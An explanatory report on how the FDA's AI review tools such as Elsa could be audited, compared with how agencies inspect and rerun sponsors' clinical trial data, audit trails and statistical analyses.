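# Auditing the AI tools that drug regulators use, compared with auditing trial data

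## The AI tools regulators use and what inspecting their reasoning could mean

A drug agency is the government body that decides whether a company may sell a medicine. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new medicines and the European Commission grants the licence. The sponsor is the company or institution that runs a clinical trial and sends its results to the agency. Its submission contains trial reports, tables of patients' laboratory values, the plan for the statistical analysis, manufacturing records and a proposed label. Agency scientists, called reviewers, read the submission, redo some of the analyses and sign an assessment.

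Since 2025, every FDA reviewer has had an AI tool to help with their work. Agencies have long checked what sponsors tell them. For example, an inspector can visit a hospital and compare a number in the submission with the hospital's own record. Checking the agency's AI tool is newer, and the auditor might be the agency's own quality staff, an inspector general, a court's expert or an outside body. The audit will depend largely on what the auditor wants to inspect.

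### An invented example

In this invented example, a trial gives a new drug to 1,200 patients, and a reviewer asks the AI tool how many met the laboratory criteria for serious drug-induced liver injury. ALT or AST, enzymes that leak out of damaged liver cells, must exceed 3 times the upper limit of normal. Bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, must also exceed 2 times its own limit. Raised enzymes alone are fairly common and often temporary, but if bilirubin is raised too, this suggests that the liver is losing function. Even a few such patients can change how an agency sees a drug.

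The tool's answer is three, but the correct count is four. The tool counted a patient only if ALT and bilirubin were both high on the same day, and its answer left out that condition. The trial's analysis plan allows up to 30 days between the two. The missed patient had ALT at 5.1 times the limit on day 57 and bilirubin at 2.3 times the limit on day 64.

This error is hard to catch. The three patients in the answer exist and meet the criteria, so a reviewer who looked up each one would find nothing wrong. Including the missing fourth patient raises the rate only from 0.25% to 0.33%. To find that patient, someone has to redo the count or learn which rule the tool applied.

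### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the tools in question run on a large language model. Such a model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which are billions of numbers. The developer sets them by training the model, which means adjusting them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

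When a reviewer types a question, the software splits it into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are specific to that input, and systems normally discard them once the answer is finished. The last layer produces the probabilities, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. It usually picks with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, Turow's account of a 2026 conference at which FDA officials described their AI work, lists this variation among the limits of current tools.

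The model's weights contain no information about a confidential submission it never saw in training, so the submission's text has to be included in the input. This is usually done through retrieval, in which search software finds passages in a store of documents that seem to match the question and gives them to the model. Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, told the conference that the agency combines retrieval with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to databases and other software. According to Turow, he presented this setup as fully traceable. That is plausible for the passages given to the model, since software can record them, but it is much less clear that what the model then did with them can be traced.

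Some tools also let the model write a short program, which other software runs on the data. In the liver example, the same-day condition could have come from such a program, from a search that matched ALT and bilirubin results by date before the model received them, or from the model's interpretation of the question. An auditor who sees only the answer "three" can't tell which.

### Three things people call the AI's reasoning

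A request to see how the tool "reasoned" is ambiguous, and the possible readings call for quite different evidence.

Inspecting a tool's reasoning could mean reading the explanation it gives when asked. If the reviewer types "How did you get three?", the tool might answer that it searched the laboratory table for patients with ALT or AST above 3 times the limit and bilirubin above 2 times, and found three. That explanation could be true and still omit the same-day condition. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, by continuing the conversation with likely tokens, so the explanation need not match the computation that led to "three".

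Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run to pages. It better deserves to be called reasoning than an explanation written afterward does, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text feeds into the answer. If it mentions matching results by patient and date, the auditor has a good lead, but the model can also apply a condition that it never writes down. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which written reasoning, or an explanation, reports what produced the answer.

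The model's computation consists of the weights and activations that turned a particular input into an output. It is complete by definition, because every influence on the model's choice of tokens passes through it. But it is a vast set of unlabeled numbers, and no single number stands for "same day". Interpretability research tries to explain outputs from these numbers.

A drug reviewer, a judge and a machine-learning engineer could each ask for "the reasoning" and mean a different one of these. All three might also be satisfied with something else, such as the program the tool ran, if it ran one. In the liver example, a single line of code requiring equal dates would answer the question faster than any explanation.

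### Elsa, from assistant to entry point

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model tool for reading, writing and summarising, and made it available to all employees, from scientific reviewers to investigators. Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and generate code for databases. The agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to pick targets for inspection. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, quoted a reviewer as saying that the tool had cut two or three days of work to six minutes.

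Staff opinion was more mixed. For *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) spoke to several officials in Elsa's first days. Two of them had asked Elsa who ran the agency and got the name of the previous commissioner, because the model's knowledge stopped at April 2024. A reviewer who uploaded test reports and asked questions about them found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers. The difference makes sense because the reviewer had put the relevant text into the model's input, whereas the officials were relying on what the weights had retained from training.

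Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, relied on the same difference when he told a conference later that month that Elsa "can't hallucinate" (invent things). He later told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it on document libraries with forced citations, but that without a library it could, like any other language model. Even this narrower claim is too strong, because a citation shows where a passage came from, not whether it supports the sentence attached to it or whether the tool found every passage that mattered. In the liver example, the tool could cite the right laboratory table for all three patients and still undercount by one.

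In July 2025, six current and former FDA officials told CNN that Elsa was useful for meeting notes and email templates, but three current employees and documents CNN had seen described it inventing studies or misrepresenting real ones, according to the passage reprinted in Mad in America's *FDA’s Artificial Intelligence is Supposed to Revolutionize Drug Approvals*. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts that employees who tested Elsa with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children, got confident wrong answers. One employee complained of losing time because Elsa required extra vigilance, and Futurism adds that Elsa could not access the documents it would have needed for real review work.

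In the agency's reply, Walsh (or Makary, in Gizmodo's version) conceded that Elsa could hallucinate, as other language models do, and Walsh added that nobody had to use it. But a government spokesman called the story a mischaracterisation and blamed disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked him what was inaccurate and got no answer.

These accounts are anonymous and don't include how many times staff used Elsa, so they can't give an error rate for Elsa in 2025 or for its later versions. They are decent evidence that staff ran into invented studies in ordinary work, and the complaint about former employees doesn't apply to the three who still worked there. An invented study is relatively easy to catch because a reviewer who searches for it won't find it, but a reviewer couldn't detect the same-day condition this way.

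In December 2025 the FDA gave all staff what it called agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, drawing on various models. The agency listed premarket reviews, the validation of reviews, inspections and meeting management among the uses. It said that the new tools were optional and that more than 70% of staff were already using Elsa. The number of steps matters to an auditor because the reviewer may see only the result of the last one. For example, an agent might fail to find the right version of the analysis plan, carry on with a default rule, count the patients and draft a paragraph for the review.

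Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), which merges more than 40 sources of application and submission data from across the FDA. The new Elsa can generate documents, analyse quantitative data, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text, and run custom agents that staff set up. The FDA also began to connect Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the data without uploading files to each chat.

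In 2025 the reviewer with the test reports chose which documents Elsa would work from, and knew what they were. With HALO, the search selects them. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who needs earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, trial evidence and reports of harm after sale. These used to sit in separate systems, but one query can now reach all of them. Athni warns that an error in retrieval or synthesis can spread through the review instead of staying inside one chat. He also worries about who will catch such errors, because the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and because reviewers who rely on the tool may lose practice in reading primary evidence.

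HALO also raises a question of access, because the FDA may not use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. Turow notes that the clumsiness of the old systems kept some of this material apart by accident, and that a merged platform removes that separation. Officials told the conference that they control access by centre and role, and test Elsa's outputs against the agency's own datasets. An auditor would want to know which documents the tool opened in a given review, even if its answer was correct.

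The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output at every stage. To verify the analytic process in the liver example, a reviewer would have to discover the same-day condition, and the agency's announcement doesn't explain how. Reviewers seem more likely to check what they can see, which is the answer and its citations.

### Who is responsible in late 2026

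Most of the people who built and promoted Elsa have left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and Mantha are gone too. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, as saying that the governance of AI across the agency had become unclear. The number of AI use cases that the FDA reported had risen by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

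In September the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, named Jared Seehafer the FDA's first Deputy Commissioner for Technology and Artificial Intelligence, responsible for strategy across the agency. Seehafer once ran a company that makes quality-management software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*), so he should be familiar with audits. The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November, and Sara Brenner is taking over from Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

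Two councils also have a part in oversight. In July 2025, Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) relayed a press report that the FDA planned one council for its internal use of AI and another for policy on AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that the agency announced in November 2026 that it had established both and that staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations. The internal council would be the natural body to take charge of an audit, but neither account mentions it examining individual AI answers.

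The phrase "super intelligence" in that last title reflects a change in federal terminology, not the capability of the tools. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The FDA (2026) adopted the new wording for new public documents on 16 November. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Older documents stand as written, and sponsors get no new duties. An auditor's search of the agency's documents therefore has to include both terms.

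### Tools at other agencies

Turow names an AI initiative at the EMA, Regulus, without describing what it does. In 2024, the EMA and the European Union's national agencies issued guiding principles for staff who use language models, which include taking care over the data they enter and checking the output. In a policy paper the same year, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency described how machine learning might make a first check of the documents in a licence application. The agency was still exploring this use, and the description offers little material for planning an audit. An auditor at either agency would first need to ask what the tool does, what data it can reach and who uses it, which the FDA has at least partly published for its own tools.

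### In what sense these tools learn

The FDA has said repeatedly that its models do not train on what staff type in or what companies submit, meaning that this material does not change the models' weights. Suppose the reviewer in the liver example notices the mistake on Monday and tells the tool that bilirubin may follow within 30 days. The correction works for the rest of that conversation because it stays in the model's input, but a colleague who asks the same question on Tuesday may well get three again. The policy could change. In 2025 Walsh told RAPS that some in industry had asked the agency to train models on its data, and that this might be worth discussing later.

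Elsa's model acquired its weights through training and, if the agency's account is right, does not learn from use. The tool still changes in other ways. The FDA has replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and by the agency's own description its teams have modified the tool often. Staff can now build custom agents with their own instructions, and the documents available to a search change as new submissions arrive. A reviewer who asked about liver injury in April 2026 and again in June was using two rather different systems under the same name. Before auditors can ask why the tool answered three, they have to establish which model, instructions and documents were in place when the reviewer asked.

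## How an agency checks a sponsor's trial data and statistics

If a sponsor reports four cases of serious liver injury, the FDA can ask where each case came from, and the sponsor must be able to show it. Inspectors visit the hospitals and companies that hold the original records, and the agency's statisticians check the submitted files. Inspectors may find that a laboratory value is wrong, but they don't usually judge whether the sponsor counted the cases properly. The statisticians can judge that, though they mostly have to accept the laboratory values in the files.

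### The records behind one number

The AI tool missed the fourth patient in the liver example. On day 57 of the trial, the hospital took blood from this patient at a scheduled visit, and its laboratory reported ALT of 204 units per litre, 5.1 times its upper limit of normal of 40. A week later, the patient returned for an unscheduled visit, and a local laboratory reported bilirubin of 46 micromoles per litre, 2.3 times the upper limit of 20. These two reports are source data, meaning the first record of an observation.

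Hospital staff enter the results in the trial's database, or the laboratory sends them there electronically. The database keeps an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted each entry. The sponsor then arranges the data into tabulated datasets, which have a standard layout with a row for each test on each patient. It derives the analysis datasets from these and uses them to compute the trial's statistics. A row in an analysis dataset might include a calculated value, such as the result as a multiple of the upper limit. A program then reads the analysis dataset, applies a rule for what counts as a case, and writes "4 (0.33%)" in the table that the reviewer sees.

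### Inspecting sponsors and trial sites

The FDA has inspected trials under its Bioresearch Monitoring programme since 1977. Inspectors visiting a sponsor use compliance programme 7348.810, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021). Contract research organisations are companies that run parts of a trial for a sponsor. A companion programme, 7348.811, covers the doctors who run the trial at each site.

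A federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.58, requires a sponsor to let FDA staff see, copy and verify its trial records. If a sponsor refuses entry or withholds records, inspectors can invoke the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The FDA centre reviewing the product requests the inspection and sends the inspectors background material such as the trial protocol and the line listings, which set out the submitted data patient by patient. The FDA also asks sponsors, in its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), for a dataset of each site's deviations from the protocol. Reviewers use it to help decide which sites to inspect. The sponsor generally gets at least five days' notice.

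The basic check is source data verification, in which someone compares a submitted value with the first record of it. For the fourth patient, an inspector would look up the ALT result for day 57 in the line listing and then find the laboratory report in the hospital's file. Starting from the listing, an inspector can find values that are wrong or have no source. But if the sponsor had left out the bilirubin result from the unscheduled visit, the inspector would have to start from the patient's file and check that each result in it reached the listing.

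Inspectors also read audit trails, because the source data and the listing can agree even if someone has changed both. Suppose someone changes the bilirubin result from 46 to 36 three months after the visit. The new value is 1.8 times the limit, so the patient no longer counts as a case. The dataset now contains only the 36, but the audit trail still shows the 46, who changed it and when.

Inspectors working under the FDA's programme take a sample of changes like this and establish who requested each change, who authorised it, who made it, when and why. They check whether anyone other than the site's staff could alter the original entries, and whether staff entered data at the time of the observation or later. They also check whether anyone could switch off the audit trail and, if so, whether anyone did during the trial and why.

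Inspectors also check when the sponsor locked the database, which means closing it to further changes. The lock should come before the sponsor's analysts learn which patients received the drug, because people who know the results could adjust the data in their favor. Inspectors find out who approved the lock and whether anyone reopened the database. If someone did, inspectors document every change made afterwards. If they see signs of trouble, they also check that the sponsor rehearsed its analysis only on masked or mock data before the lock.

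Much of an inspection covers the sponsor's own checks on the trial. Sponsors employ monitors, who visit sites or review their data remotely. Inspectors read the monitors' reports to see whether the monitors compared the trial's forms with source documents, whether they did so for all patients or only a sample, and whether anyone followed up on the problems they found. Inspectors also collect the contracts with outside companies and identify who at the sponsor can approve a dataset for submission. Reviewing the sponsor's checks lets a few inspectors learn something about sites they will never visit, but only if the sponsor's monitoring was good.

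FDA inspectors normally read only the certificates showing that a sponsor's internal audits took place, not the audit reports. They also don't assess the scientific results or the quality of the protocol. If they find significant violations, they list them on Form 483, and the sponsor has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its response before deciding what to do next.

### Rerunning the analysis

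The files that the agency's statisticians receive should let them trace a result to the analysis dataset behind it, and from there to the tabulated data. In its guide, the FDA asks for both kinds of dataset, a definition file that describes every variable, and a reviewer's guide in which the sponsor explains how it built the datasets and which software it used. The FDA's guide consists of recommendations, but some of the underlying data standards are compulsory, and the FDA's software checks for the required datasets when a submission arrives.

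The agency asks for laboratory results in both international and conventional units, the reference ranges that the sponsor used, and every test, including those from unscheduled visits and local laboratories. Without the request for every test, the files might never have included the fourth patient's bilirubin result.

Now follow the count of liver-injury cases backwards. The reviewer starts from "4 (0.33%)" in the table and finds the program that produced it. Somewhere in that program is a condition on the two dates, which might look like this:

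`0 <= bilirubin_day - alt_day <= 30`

The reviewer can compare this line with the statistical analysis plan, in which the sponsor sets out its calculations in advance. The line is correct because it matches the plan's 30-day window. If the programmer had made the AI tool's mistake, the line would read `bilirubin_day == alt_day`, and anyone who knew the plan could see the problem. For the fourth patient, the two dates in the analysis dataset are 7 days apart. The tabulated data contain the two original results, which an inspector can compare with the laboratory reports.

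The reviewer can also change the rule and recount without asking the sponsor's programmer to explain their reasoning. Changing 30 to 0 lowers the count to three, while changing it to 14 leaves the count at four.

The FDA asks for the code behind the primary and secondary efficacy analyses, which test whether the drug works, and for any code behind the clinical studies section of the drug's label. But it doesn't mention the code for safety tables, such as a count of liver injuries, so a reviewer may have to request that program or write one.

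If the sponsor's program contains the wrong rule, rerunning it gives the same wrong number, but a reviewer who writes a new program from the analysis plan will probably get a different number and start looking for the reason. Writing a new program takes more work, and it only helps if the plan is clear enough that two programmers would read it the same way.

The plan is also the main protection against a kind of error that rerunning can't detect at all. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the sponsor tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit. The chance that at least one of them does is

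$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a sponsor tries several analyses and submits only the successful one, a reviewer who reruns it will get the same result. Statisticians call this practice p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect. In the slides *Open-source software for regulatory submissions and regulatory environments*, FDA statistician Schuette warns sponsors against p-hacking and notes that good software doesn't prevent it. A plan written before the results makes p-hacking visible, because the reviewer can see which analysis the sponsor had committed to.

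### What happened when the FDA tried to run other people's code

Real submissions are confidential, so outsiders rarely see what happens when an agency reruns a sponsor's analysis. The best public evidence comes from the R Consortium, a non-profit that supports R, a free programming language for statistics. Since 2021, a working group of drug-company and FDA staff has sent test submissions built with R to the agency. The group uses simulated data and publishes everything, including the problems.

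The first test went to the FDA in November 2021, through the same electronic gateway as a real application. It contained four outputs (tables and figures) for a simulated trial with 254 patients, together with the R scripts, a reviewer's guide and a package of the group's own R functions. At a meeting a few days later (minutes in R Consortium, 2021), the FDA called the submission partially successful. Its analyst had generated tables but couldn't find the group's package, having overlooked the unpacking instructions in the reviewer's guide. Other R packages failed because they depended on packages missing from the analyst's computer, and the analyst lacked permission to write files in the location the scripts used.

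None of these faults involved the statistics, but the FDA said that in a real application they would have led to at least one formal request for information. It asked for a chart of all the packages that the code depended on, directly or indirectly, and suggested a meeting before submission to go through the installation. The group resubmitted in February 2022. This time FDA staff installed everything, reran the scripts and reproduced the results, according to the R Consortium's *Successful R-based Test Package Submitted to FDA* (2022). They also wrote their own R programs to evaluate the results independently.

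A second test, of an interactive application, passed FDA review in September 2023. An auditor can learn more from the third, because the group also sent the code that derives the analysis datasets from the tabulated data, so reviewers could check an earlier step in the process. They reproduced the four analyses from the first test, but the primary analysis now had quite different p-values. The new team had found discrepancies in the original analysis datasets and changed the derivation. The FDA reviewer asked which result was correct but couldn't settle it, according to the R Consortium's notes from January 2024, because the submission didn't include a statistical analysis plan. The reviewer also asked why the team had filled in missing values from earlier visits when the questionnaire data had no missing values.

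Both versions ran, but that couldn't show which one the trial should have used. The group resubmitted, and the FDA sent its final letter in August 2024. In *News from R Submissions Working Group*, Leng and Laxamana (2024) sort most of the FDA's comments from all three tests into three groups: clear documentation of the computing environment, clear documentation of the data-processing rules and statistical methods, and good statistical practice, such as avoiding p-hacking. Only the first is a particular concern with free software, while the other two apply whatever programming language the sponsor uses.

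The group's fourth test tried to get round the installation problems by sending the whole computing environment along with the code, using two technologies. WebAssembly lets a program run inside a web browser, and Docker packs a program together with the software it needs into a "container". Reviewers tried them in about 15 computing environments (Nantz 2025, *Minutes 2025-12-05*). WebAssembly ran well, and the reviewers solved the few problems they had with Docker. But Docker needs a piece of Windows software that the FDA had meanwhile banned from its reviewers' computers for security reasons. In its letter of May 2026, summarised in the R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), the agency concluded that containers still needed manual configuration and might not be robust enough for submissions. Even with the WebAssembly version, reviewers had to restore the right packages before they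 could build the application.

In the fifth test, the group specified R version 4.4.3, which most FDA reviewers' computers didn't have. When a reviewer tried version 4.5.0, the installation failed because a supporting tool only worked with the older version. The reviewers also objected to a step that converted the submitted data into another format before the analysis. According to Nantz, they treat the submitted datasets as the "source of truth" in their own programs, and the extra step would have given them another set of files to verify. The group agreed to remove the step.

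Some sponsors who submitted analyses in R have received requests for equivalent code in SAS, the commercial software traditionally used for most submissions. The R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026), which is based on a discussion with FDA staff but isn't official guidance, traces some of these requests to code that reviewers couldn't run or follow. Typical problems were internal packages that the sponsor hadn't included, file paths that existed only on the sponsor's network, and functions nested so deeply that a reader couldn't tell where a result came from. The working group adds that programming with language models makes such code easier to produce.

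The tests used simulated data, the reviewers were patient, and the sponsors wanted to be checked. Even so, most first attempts ran into some obstacle. The tests are good evidence that FDA staff can rerun and reprogram an analysis, but they don't show how often reviewers do so for real applications.

### The missing audit trail at Applied Therapeutics

In 2024 Applied Therapeutics, a New York biotechnology company, was seeking approval for govorestat, a drug for classic galactosemia, a rare disease in which the body can't process a sugar found in milk. Its application included a trial in 47 children. The trial measured whether the drug worked using assessments recorded in Q-global, a web-based system run by the test publisher Pearson.

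On 25 March 2024 the FDA announced that it would inspect one of the trial's sites. Two days later, a vendor working for the company deleted electronic data from Q-global for all 47 children at every site, including the audit trails. This account comes from the FDA's warning letter of 27 November, *Applied Therapeutics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 696833* (2024). When inspectors visited the company in late April, they could no longer check those records. They first reported the loss of data for 11 children at one site, and the full extent came out later.

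The company replied that the vendor had acted without consulting it. It had recovered the data from a backup, except for 11 tests, and also had PDF and paper copies of the score reports from before the deletion. The FDA did not allege that anyone had deleted the data to hide something, but it found the reply inadequate because without the electronic data and audit trails it couldn't verify that the results were accurate, consistent and complete. A copy of a score report can't show whether somebody changed the answers before the copy was made.

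The FDA cited a failure to give inspectors access to records, which violates 21 CFR 312.58. The agency also has regulations on electronic records that require audit trails, but under its inspection programme it generally chooses not to enforce some of their provisions, including those on audit trails. It therefore relied largely on its right of access, which was of limited use because the records were gone by the time the inspectors arrived.

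The letter's second finding shows what a site visit can add. Inspectors discovered that a supplier had mislabelled the strength of the drug, so sites gave children only 80% of the planned dose between March and June 2021. The company told the sites about the error that June, but its report to the FDA listed the doses in the protocol instead of those the children received, and it gave the agency no analysis of the error. A statistician could have rerun the analysis from the submitted data without noticing the error, because the data contained the planned doses.

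The FDA refused to approve govorestat at around the same time. Pink Sheet's *Deleted Clinical Trial Data Derailed Applied Therapeutics' Govorestat NDA* attributes the refusal partly to the deleted data and partly to the dosing errors, so it isn't clear how much the missing audit trails mattered on their own. Investors sued, and according to their complaint (Kaplan Fox, 2024), the company's share price fell by more than 80% after the refusal and the chief executive stepped down shortly afterwards. The company said it would reapply or appeal.

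### What the checks can miss

Inspectors see only a sample of sites and, at each site, a sample of records. Suppose a trial has 40 sites, two of which have falsified data, and inspectors pick four at random. The chance that they miss both is

$$\frac{36 \times 35}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.81$$

The FDA is more likely to inspect a site whose data look strange, but a careful fraudster will try to produce data that look ordinary.

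Inspectors can also miss fraud. A doctor who invents a patient can write a false clinic note and enter matching values in the database on the same day. The source data will agree with the submission, and the audit trail will show a prompt entry that nobody changed. Source data verification establishes that the submission matches the first record, but not that the first record is true. To expose the fraud, an inspector needs evidence the doctor does not control, such as the laboratory's own records or the hospital's appointment system.

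The FDA also cannot confirm why a sponsor's statistician chose the 30-day window, though it can ask. The statistician may have had a good medical reason, or may have copied the window from an earlier trial without much thought. The FDA does not need to know which, because the statistician writes the rule down before seeing the results, and a program then applies it. Reviewers can criticise the rule and check that the program follows it, whatever the statistician's motives. Nobody had written down the AI tool's same-day condition in this way.

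This arrangement depends on a precise plan. If the plan specifies only a count of "cases of serious liver injury", the programmer has to choose the time window, possibly after seeing the data. A sponsor's machine-learning model raises further problems, because training produces its rule and nobody may be able to find that rule by reading the code.

### Five properties that make trial data inspectable

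The two checks rely on five properties, but a trial can have most of them and still be impossible to verify. The third R test had code that ran, but no plan to judge it against. At Applied Therapeutics, the FDA had a right to see the audit trails, but they no longer existed.

- **A traceable origin.** An inspector can get from the four cases in the table to four patients, and from each patient to the laboratory reports, and can also start from a laboratory report and find out whether it reached the table.
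- **Protection against alteration.** Any change to a record leaves the old value in place, with a name, a date and a reason, and the people under inspection can't erase that history.
- **A plan fixed in advance.** The rule for counting cases exists in writing from before anyone knew the results, in enough detail that two programmers would apply it the same way.
- **An analysis that can be rerun.** Someone outside the company can get the same number from the same data on their own computer, and can then change the rule to see what happens. This is easier with a short statistical program than with a language model.
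- **A legal right of access.** The inspector can demand the records, and the sponsor has to keep them in a state in which the inspector can use them.

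## How an agency checks a model that a sponsor has trained

Suppose the sponsor in the liver example had trained a model on old trials to recognise serious liver injury, instead of writing a rule in code. The reviewer could run the model and see that it counts four patients, but any time window it uses would be somewhere in its weights.

Regulators mostly limit what a sponsor's model may decide and ask for evidence that it does that one job well. They have some experience with this, as the FDA's drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

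### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA describes its approach in a 2025 draft guidance for sponsors, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers models that produce information for a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office work, such as drafting a submission, that has no effect on patients, drug quality or study results.

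An agency checks a model to establish its credibility, which the FDA defines as evidence-based trust in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the specific question the model is meant to help answer and its role in the decision. A model that is credible for choosing which patients to monitor isn't necessarily credible for counting liver injuries.

The sponsor states the question (step 1) and the context of use (step 2), then rates the risk of a wrong decision (step 3). It writes a plan for testing the model (step 4), carries it out (step 5) and reports the results, including any departures from the plan (step 6). The sponsor then decides whether the model is adequate for that use (step 7), and the FDA can disagree.

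The FDA illustrates the early steps with an invented Drug A, which sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that those at low risk can go home. The question is which participants are at low enough risk to skip hospital monitoring. The context of use is that the model's prediction alone determines who goes home.

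The risk rating combines the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. For Drug A both are high, because nothing else checks the model and a participant could have the reaction at home. In the agency's other example, a camera system checks whether vials of Drug B, an injectable, contain the right volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

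How reassuring that sample is depends on its size, which the FDA doesn't give. Suppose the camera system overlooks a fault that leaves 2% of the vials underfilled, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials per batch. The chance that none of the 50 is underfilled is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

So the sample would miss the fault in about a third of the affected batches. An independent check reduces a model's influence only as far as it can catch the model's mistakes, and the same is true of a reviewer's spot checks of an AI tool's answers.

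### Planning and running the test

How much the sponsor has to disclose depends on the risk. For a low-risk model, the FDA may want very little. For a high-risk one, it may want the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the reasons for choosing this kind of model, how the sponsor trained it and on which data, and how those data were labeled. If the sponsor started from a pretrained model, the FDA also wants to know what data that model was trained on. A sponsor that builds on a commercial language model may struggle to answer, because developers rarely disclose their training data in full.

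The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example by coming from another trial or health system. Otherwise the model might score well because it has learned the peculiarities of the patients in the development data. The sponsor reports measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model identifies), each with a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together.

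The confidence interval matters most when a model appears to make no mistakes. Suppose the Drug A model labels 300 test participants as low risk, and none of them has the reaction. The highest reaction rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

The true rate among people sent home could therefore be as high as 1 in 100. The sponsor and the FDA would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a reaction that can kill.

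The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out, including how well the model has to perform. Agreeing on that standard early prevents the sponsor from quietly lowering it after seeing the results, much as a statistical analysis plan does in a trial.

If the model falls short, the sponsor can test it more rigorously, add training data or safeguards, try another kind of model, or narrow or abandon the use. It can also bring in other evidence so that decisions depend less on the model, though this doesn't make the model easier to understand. For Drug A, the sponsor might add a blood test six hours after the dose and send home only participants who pass both checks.

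### Where the rules stand in late 2026

FDA guidance contains recommendations, and the FDA lists this one as a draft that is not for implementation. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* also describes it as pending, and no final version appears to have been published by December. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) also includes a draft on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a July addition on how to assure the software of AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

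In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly issued ten general principles for AI in drug development, covering matters such as a clear context of use, the documentation of data and the design of models. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) treats traceable, suitable data as mandatory under these principles. But the FDA says companies "can consider" them, so a sponsor that departs from them hasn't broken a rule. M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development, also became final in January 2026. According to the law firm, it covers AI models, and sponsors are expected to disclose the limits of what they can explain about a model.

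The European Union's proposed Annex 22 is stricter. It would add a chapter on AI to the rules for good manufacturing practice, which factories have to follow. The European Commission published a draft in July 2025 and took comments until that October. The limits described here come from the draft, so a company or auditor should check the text in force before relying on them.

Annex 22 deals with models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft requires these models to be static, so they can't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It rules out language models for critical uses, but a factory could still use them for less important tasks if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking the output.

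The FDA's draft is more permissive than the European approach about models that keep learning. The agency acknowledges that some models adapt without human intervention, and asks sponsors to monitor them and evaluate the changes. The European approach makes an audit much easier, because the model an inspector tests is the same one that made the earlier decisions, but it also excludes some models that might work better because they adapt.

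### PROCOVA, where a poor model costs only precision

PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, is a statistical procedure from the company Unlearn.AI. The EMA qualified it in 2022, meaning that the agency accepts it for a stated use, in this case analyzing mid- and late-stage trials with a continuous outcome, such as a score on a memory test.

A model trained on patients from earlier trials predicts how each new patient would do without the drug. It uses only baseline data, which the trial collects before treatment. The trial still assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo. The statistician then uses the predictions to correct for chance differences between the two groups.

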